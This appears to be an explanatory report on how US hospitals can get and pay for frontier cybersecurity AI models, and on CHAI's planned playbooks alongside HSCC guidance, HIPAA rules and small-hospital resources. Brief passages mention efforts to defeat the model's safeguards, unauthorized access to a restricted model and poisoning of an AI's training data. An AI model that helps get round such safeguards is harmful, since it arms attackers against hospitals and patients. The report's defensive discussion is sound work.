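Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and it would cover nearly everything a hospital might do short of a penetration test. Applicants must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let their programs use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Hospitals that don't yet have basic account security will find these conditions hard to meet, and they probably need help the most.

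Red Team Access requires much more. The hospital would have to run background checks on its testers, use devices it controls and limit outbound network traffic. It would also have to name the team's leader, document its security program and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications. A large university system might meet these requirements, but most other hospitals would hire a testing firm, which has to apply in its own name and get a further approval before it can use Claude on behalf of customers. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and give the hospital only results they have reviewed.

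Hospitals have an extra reason to read the conditions on data, because a security engineer who pastes a server log or database sample into a request may be sending the supplier protected health information. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to a Mythos model, and the model's answers, for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. The hospital needs either a contract that covers patient data or a way to remove that data first. Anthropic is developing a version that would leave the stored data on the customer's own systems, but it is not yet generally available.

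### What a review would cost

Anthropic charges by the token, a chunk of text usually shorter than a word. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a review that used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $1,000 for input and $500 for output, or $1,500 in total. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, the input would be enough to read ten million lines once or a million lines ten times. Repeated reading is closer to how an agent works.

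| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Same review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, once free credits ran out | $25 | $125 | $3,750 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $1,500 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, current | $8 | $40 | $1,200 |

The current prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. A faster mode costs twice as much, which might be worthwhile during an attack but hardly for a routine review. Fable 5.2 still passes many cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, so the Mythos price is the better guide for a security team.

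Staff time will usually cost more than the tokens. Suppose the $1,500 review produced 100 findings, and an engineer who costs the hospital $75 an hour spent two hours checking each one. The checking would cost $15,000, ten times as much as the model, before any repairs. A more accurate model that cost twice as much could easily be cheaper overall if it raised fewer false alarms.

### Which health organizations have access

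The announcements and press coverage do not name any hospital or health system that has used a Mythos model or OpenAI's specialized security models. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in June that health care was among the industries joining Glasswing but declined to name the new members. Tampa General is an Anthropic customer, but that does not mean it has access to Mythos.

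CHAI's Brian Anderson told Digital Health Insights that some members "may get early access." He did not name the members who had taken part in Glasswing and Daybreak, so they could all work for security companies.

Some hospitals probably have access by now, because Defense Access has been open to applicants since October and the target for a decision is two days. Hospitals have little reason to announce which tools they use to look for their weaknesses.

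### Whether more defenders should have access

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. In late August, OpenAI and more than 150 other organizations signed an open letter with a similar message, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter names hospitals among the services at risk and says defenders have a limited time to repair old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become widespread. It asks governments to give hospitals "access to capable defensive AI, authorized testing, and hands-on support", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Signatories that sell AI or security services would profit from wider use, and OpenAI's free credits could lead to paid subscriptions when they run out. The request makes sense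 regardless of who profits, because a hospital cannot repair a flaw it does not know about.

In May, when Anthropic had only about 50 partners, some security experts raised the opposite concern, that each new user gives criminals another way to get the model. By then, somebody had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through another company's systems, according to Crypto Valley Journal. A thief who took over a hospital's Defense Access account would get a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic's requirements for keys and authentication are meant to prevent this, but Anthropic relies partly on applicants' own statements that they comply.

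The safeguards on the public version might also fail. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a general method of defeating its safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them.

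Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI influence which defenders are well equipped, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A hospital that lost access during an incident could reapply, but it would have to wait seven days if Anthropic treated it like a rejected applicant.

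The case for keeping defenders from using Mythos 5 has become weak, because criminals can already download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon argued in June that companies should share more of what they learned about these models, because open-source models could soon do the same things. He also wanted guardrails, and the case for those is stronger with the newest models, which no open-weight model yet matches.

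Hospitals can get much of the defensive benefit of frontier models without direct access and with little added risk. They can use security products that return only patches and alerts, which leave little for a thief to steal. A testing firm with its own approval to use the models can run the penetration tests. Direct access would mainly help larger health systems that write a lot of their own software and have the staff to check the model's findings.

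## Existing guidance, the risk assessment tool and small hospitals

CHAI, quoted by PYMNTS, calls its planned playbooks "the sector's first practical, peer-developed guidance on frontier model cyber risk and readiness". Without the words "frontier model", the claim would be false, because since 2019 the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) has been publishing free cybersecurity guidance by people who work in health care. The HSCC's *Q2 2026 Report* (2026) lists 37 publications, on subjects including old technology, incident response and keeping a hospital running during an attack.

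HSCC also started on AI earlier, forming an AI task group of 115 health care organizations in October 2024, 22 months before CHAI announced its own group. The task group published a guide to suppliers' AI in April 2026 and a guide to governing AI securely in June. Its cyber operations and defense team also planned three playbooks. According to HSCC's November 2025 preview, they would cover recovery from AI incidents, threat intelligence for clinical work, and security operations for AI systems.

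The cyber operations playbooks are late. In November 2025 HSCC expected to publish the task group's documents by the end of March 2026, but in July it listed a single "AI Cyber Operations and Defense Playbook" for August. In October ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness office, credited HSCC with two AI guides that year, the ones from April and June. The playbook had probably not appeared by then, at least six months after the original date, although ASPR may have left it out because the post was about deploying AI. The delay is a bad sign for CHAI's deadline, since HSCC's task group had a long head start.

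Even if HSCC had published its playbook on time, most of CHAI's claim would still hold. HSCC's preview mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a model learns from, and how to restore a model after an attack. The existing material on criminals who use AI consists mostly of warnings. Health-ISAC published its bulletin on Mythos three months before CHAI's announcement. On November 13, the FBI released a report about attackers' use of the AI hacking program Artex, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) passed the report on to hospitals. If CHAI publishes playbooks that give staff step-by-step instructions for dealing with such attackers, they may well be the first in the sector to do so.

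### Securing a hospital's AI and stopping attackers who use AI

Suppose a hospital buys an AI program that reads chest X-rays. An attacker could tamper with the images the manufacturer used to train it, or steal patient data through the supplier's systems. To reduce these risks, the hospital can question the supplier about its data and subcontractors, limit who may change the program, and keep a way to read X-rays without it. These steps don't stop a criminal from using an AI model to break into the payroll server, which could happen even if the hospital owned no AI.

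HSCC's two guides deal with the AI that hospitals use. The first helps hospitals identify the AI in their suppliers' products. Hospitals often have outdated vendor lists, and a product may contain AI from subcontractors or open-source projects that the vendor never mentioned, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). The second, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), covers who in a hospital approves an AI tool, who monitors it and who responds when it fails. Its appendices include a threat model, a vendor questionnaire and a template for an incident response playbook.

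The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to address both problems. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft deals with securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) reports that NIST took comments on the draft until January 30, 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The draft is written for every industry, so a hospital would have to work out how to apply the advice to devices such as infusion pumps.

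| Document | AI the hospital uses | Attackers who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| HSCC guide to suppliers' AI, April 2026 | Main subject | Outside its stated scope |
| HSCC governance guide, June 2026 | Main subject | Outside its stated scope |
| HSCC cyber operations playbooks, planned | Main subject | Perhaps, through threat intelligence |
| CHAI governance playbooks, May 2026 | Main subject | Outside their eight headings |
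| NIST draft profile, December 2025 | Covered | Covered, for all industries |
| CHAI cybersecurity playbooks, planned | Unclear | Main subject |

A hospital that defends itself with AI faces both problems, because the agent that Brian Anderson suggested for responding to intruders is itself an AI system that needs protecting. HSCC's governance guide already has sections on AI agents, the accounts that software uses, and falling back to manual work. CHAI could refer readers to those sections and focus its own work on what the agent should do during an attack.

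Unapproved AI tools raise both problems. In the November article on overstretched security teams, Geller reported that employees' use of such tools, known as "shadow AI", was leading to breaches. A security team cannot protect a tool it doesn't know about and may not notice when an intruder uses one to get at patient data.

### How a cyber risk assessment works

An assessment starts with a list of systems and what each one does for patients. The assessor then asks who might attack each system, how they would get in and how much harm they would do. The assessor next checks the safeguards already in place, because a flaw in a server that only two people can reach is less urgent than the same flaw in a server open to the internet. Finally, the assessor ranks the remaining risks and decides what to fix first.

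The ranking should also take account of the work involved. Suppose staff at a small hospital can log in from home with only a password, the patient records server is patched monthly, and an MRI scanner runs on an operating system that nobody patches anymore. The assessor puts the chance of a break-in through the remote login at 10% a year and expects one to disrupt the hospital for 20 days, so the expected loss is 2 days a year. Requiring a second proof of identity would cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss to 0.4 days. The table applies the same method to all three weaknesses, with invented figures.

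| Remedy | Expected days lost a year, before and after | Staff hours needed | Days saved per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity for remote login | 2.0, then 0.4 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Weekly patches for the record server | 1.0, then 0.4 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Separating the MRI scanner from the network | 0.2, then 0.05 | 30 | 0.5 |

If frontier models made attackers three times as likely to exploit unpatched software but no better at stealing passwords, weekly patches would save 3.0 days per 100 hours and separating the scanner would save 1.5. The hospital should still fix its remote login first. Patching would become the first priority only if exploitation became more than four times as likely.

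A tool for frontier AI risk has to include such a multiplier, either as a visible number or as part of a rating such as "high" or "critical". There is too little evidence from real attacks in 2026 to determine what the number should be, so a good tool would let the hospital try several values and see whether the order of repairs changes. If the same repair comes first every time, the hospital does not need the exact figure.

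Expected days lost is also a crude measure, because it counts twenty days without a billing system the same as twenty days without an emergency department. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to judge the harm. HSCC's governance guide similarly requires that clinicians on committees that approve AI tools have real authority over decisions that affect care, not only a chance to comment.

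### What existing tools measure

The health department's voluntary Cybersecurity Performance Goals are its shortest guidance on what to fix first. They include multi-factor authentication, a list of the organization's equipment and software, prompt patching and an incident plan. The department issued them in January 2024 as ten "essential" and ten "enhanced" goals. It put the equipment list and network segmentation among the enhanced goals, although a hospital needs the list before it can patch reliably.

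ASPR's free Risk Identification and Site Criticality toolkit (RISC 2.0) has a cyber module that lets a hospital compare itself with the goals and other basic practices. The module mainly covers the third step of an assessment, checking safeguards. HSCC's free SMART toolkit helps with the first two steps by mapping which outside technology and services a hospital's work depends on and how much damage the loss of each would do.

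These tools would find many of the weaknesses that attackers used in 2026, most of which were old. Replacing them with a frontier AI tool would waste a lot of work. The new tool would be more useful as an addition, with questions about how long tasks such as patching take. A hospital that installs every patch within 28 days might truthfully report that it patches on time and still be exposed for most of the month. The tool could collect the date of each of the last five urgent patches and the date the last computer received it.

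A hospital can satisfy a checklist by installing detection software, even if nobody is there to read its alarms. The tool should therefore have hospitals estimate how many minutes would pass before someone with the authority to disconnect a computer saw the warning. It could also have them report whether the vendor of their patient record system has searched its own code with a current AI model, and where ambulances would go if the nearest other hospital were down at the same time.

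CHAI has not published a design for its tool, and these questions do not come from its plans. Healthcare Dive called it an "AI cyber risk assessment tool" in August, which could mean that it will assess risks from AI, use AI to assess risks, or do both.

Whatever form the risk assessment tool takes, it will need a date on it. Models' cyber abilities are growing so fast that a rating CHAI set in December might be too low by summer, so someone will have to keep revising the tool after the work group finishes its first documents.

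A longer list of weaknesses would also be of little use to a hospital that already knows of more than it can repair. The tool would be most useful to such a hospital if it took the number of staff hours available that month and listed only the few repairs that fit.

### What small hospitals have to work with

Anderson and Randy Arvay of Duke Health want playbooks that small hospitals can use and afford. Arvay also told Digital Health Insights that the group wants actionable practices "with technical depth". Those aims are in tension. A small hospital's IT staff may not include a security specialist who can use the technical depth, and even practices that require no purchase can take more hours than the staff have.

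In summarizing its report *On the Edge*, the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) described small and rural hospitals, family clinics, nursing facilities and community health centers as "only marginally prepared" for attacks on care and on their ability to pay bills. HSCC has an interest in saying so, since the report recommends more support before stricter regulation, but other accounts are similar. CyberExperts' *Rural Hospitals Strengthen Defenses with Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Lifeline* describes thin margins, tiny IT teams and hospitals without email security or multi-factor authentication.

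Duke Health, unlike a 25-bed hospital, can consider paying for someone to watch its network around the clock. At $75 an hour, keeping one analyst on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year would cost about $657,000, and the hospital would have to employ at least five people to allow for leave and illness. If 20 small hospitals shared the service, each would pay about $33,000, but a single analyst would struggle to respond if criminals attacked several of them on the same night.

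HSCC's governance guide shows one way to write guidance for hospitals of different sizes. It advises hospitals with fewer than 200 beds to give the work to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator, such as the compliance officer. They may need a separate committee only once they run, for example, five AI systems or a single high-risk one. Hospitals with 200 to 500 beds should have a standing subcommittee, and larger ones should have a full committee that reports to the board. This is sensible, but the guide is more than 80 pages long, and the part-time coordinator still has to find the parts that apply to a small hospital.

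Cybersecurity is harder to scale down than committee work. A small hospital can hold fewer meetings because it has fewer AI tools to discuss, but an attacker can exploit an unpatched server there as easily as in a large hospital. CHAI's playbooks could address this by listing, for each step, the hours and skills it requires and what to do if the hospital has nobody with those skills.

Isaiah Nathaniel, the community health center CISO on the leadership council, argued in the August announcement that conditions in "underserved and lower-resourced communities" were a reason for a new playbook. He brings the group direct knowledge of those conditions. A better way to check whether small hospitals can use the playbook would be to give a draft to a hospital with two IT employees and count how many of its steps they can finish in a month.

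### Help that is already available

Free help has existed for some time, but many hospitals did not use it at first. In June 2024 the White House announced offers from technology companies to rural hospitals. By September about 350 of some 1,800 (about 19%) had used them, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House’s free cyber* (2024), though only three months had passed. Microsoft counted more than 550 rural hospitals in its own program by March 2025, nearly a third of the national total. These figures measure how many hospitals signed up for help, but not how many weaknesses they then repaired.

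Experts who spoke to Connecticut Public (2024) when the offers were new thought the offers failed to address two important problems. Hospitals would still depend on flawed software from other companies, and they would still lack on-site staff to monitor their systems. Both criticisms still apply, because flaws in purchased software have become easier to find since then, and a free security product may give a small IT team one more source of alarms to check.

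The newest federal effort, Project Lifeline 250, began in South Carolina on October 26, 2026. The White House's cyber office and the health department run it, and it could produce lessons for health care nationwide (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). It connects rural hospitals with technology companies that provide free services for six months (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). The project is modeled on an earlier one for water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). The partners will evaluate the technologies for use across the country (Muoio, 2026, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*).

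The pilot should run until late April 2027, so CHAI's playbooks should come out during that time if the group keeps to its schedule. The pilot's hospitals would be good places to test the playbooks, since they will have outside help. But a playbook that works there might fail elsewhere once the free services end.

Larger sums are available through the federal Rural Health Transformation Program, which will spend $50 billion over five years. Cybersecurity is one of its priority uses, and hospitals can receive money through their states, according to the consultancy RSM. States with approved plans split half of the total equally, which comes to $500 million each if all 50 take part. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *South Dakota gets $90M for rural health IT, cybersecurity*, the state has put $90 million toward rural health technology and cybersecurity, on top of more than $31 million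 in grants for 28 projects at 20 health systems.

The headline figure does not separate cybersecurity from other technology, so hospitals may spend much of the money on new record systems or telemedicine. Grants also suit purchases better than salaries, which continue after the grant runs out. A shared monitoring service could be a good use of state money because it would give small hospitals the staff they lack, but the state would have to decide at the start who will pay for it in the sixth year.

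### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

CHAI's playbooks are voluntary for hospitals. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is the main binding rule on the security of electronic patient data. It applies to most health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. In late 2024 the Biden administration proposed the first major update to the rule in more than ten years. The update would mandate multi-factor authentication, equipment inventories and network maps, and set stricter requirements for encryption, risk analysis, testing, suppliers and recovery plans.

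That is close to what a defensive playbook would recommend. The proposal would also require hospitals to patch critical risks within 15 days and high risks within 30. The 15-day limit would be an improvement for many hospitals, but it would still be slow compared with an attacker using a frontier model.

The update is not in force. The health department had planned a final rule for May 2026 but now projects July 2027 and has moved the rule to its list of long-term actions, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates can change. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the department received nearly 5,000 comments. The law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed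 Until 2027* expects that the department may revise or delay some provisions.

The delay leaves CHAI more room to offer guidance, since hospitals have no new federal standard to work toward in the meantime. It also removes some pressure on hospitals, whose boards are more likely to pay for an inventory that the law requires than one that a coalition recommends. The existing Security Rule remains fully enforceable and already requires an analysis of the risks to patient data. If CHAI's tool produced a record that met that requirement, a small hospital that used it would have a document it already needs.

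Following some voluntary guidance can also affect legal penalties. Under a law passed in January 2021, the health department must consider whether an organization had followed recognized security practices for the previous 12 months when it decides on penalties under the Security Rule. NIST's framework counts, and so do the Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices, which HSCC and the department wrote together. CHAI's playbooks would not count automatically, but CHAI could make them more valuable with little extra work by showing which recognized practice each step helps to satisfy.

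### CHAI's standing and its members' interests

HSCC has the stronger official position. ASPR coordinates the government's work on the sector's cybersecurity and develops best practices with industry through HSCC. In mid-2026, HSCC's cybersecurity group had 23 government organizations as members, 13 of them federal. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association called HSCC's governance guide "a must-read for all healthcare organizations, vendors and suppliers".

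CHAI has also had links with the government. 24x7's *Coalition for Health AI Unveils Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* reported that John Halamka of Mayo Clinic, a CHAI founder, spoke of collaboration with "experienced federal agencies" on its early blueprint. Federal officials also once served as observers and non-voting liaisons. Those roles never gave CHAI power to set rules, and they are poor evidence of what officials in a later administration think of it. In October, ASPR pointed hospitals to HSCC's guides and the department's own tools but did not mention CHAI's work group.

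CHAI therefore has to persuade hospitals by the quality of what it publishes. Its advantages include a much larger membership than HSCC's cybersecurity group and an existing partnership with the Joint Commission. If the voluntary AI certification that the Joint Commission is developing ever also drew on the cybersecurity playbooks, hospitals would have a stronger reason to adopt them. But it would burden hospitals if CHAI's and HSCC's playbooks used different terms or gave different instructions. Coordination may be awkward at the end of 2026 because HSCC's longtime executive director, Greg Garcia, plans to retire on December 31, the day CHAI's documents are due.

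The security companies among CHAI's members bring knowledge that hospitals lack. They see attacks on many customers, while a single hospital may experience one serious attack in a decade. Rubrik, which joined CHAI in July 2026, sells software for backing up and restoring data. It could explain in detail why hospitals fail to restore their records after an attack, which the playbooks should cover.

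Security vendors also have a commercial interest in what the playbook recommends. Josh Howell, Rubrik's chief technology officer for health care, said hospitals need to "monitor, govern, and rewind AI actions". It is reasonable to require that an AI agent's actions can be undone, particularly if the agent can disconnect computers. But Tarre noted that security vendors see an opening to expand from backup into the oversight of AI systems, and a playbook that listed "rewind" as a necessary feature would help Rubrik make that move. The public record does not show whether Rubrik belongs to the work group, so this example illustrates the conflict of interest but is not evidence that it has affected the drafts.

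HSCC handles the conflict partly by denying a vote to its 50 advisor companies. Its 423 owner-operators, a category that includes trade associations, can vote. Companies still do much of the writing. Of the three people who led the governance guide, one works for Google and another for Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals. But HSCC prints the names and employers of its main authors, so readers of the advice on assessing vendors can see who had an interest in it. CHAI could do the same for everyone who drafts a playbook.

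The recommendations should also specify results rather than products. A hospital told to "restore the medication records within 24 hours from a copy that an intruder could not have changed" could use software it already owns, a cheaper product or a service it shares with its neighbors, and could test whether it meets that standard. An instruction to buy a "cyber resilience platform" would send the hospital to a vendor without guaranteeing that it could restore the records in time.
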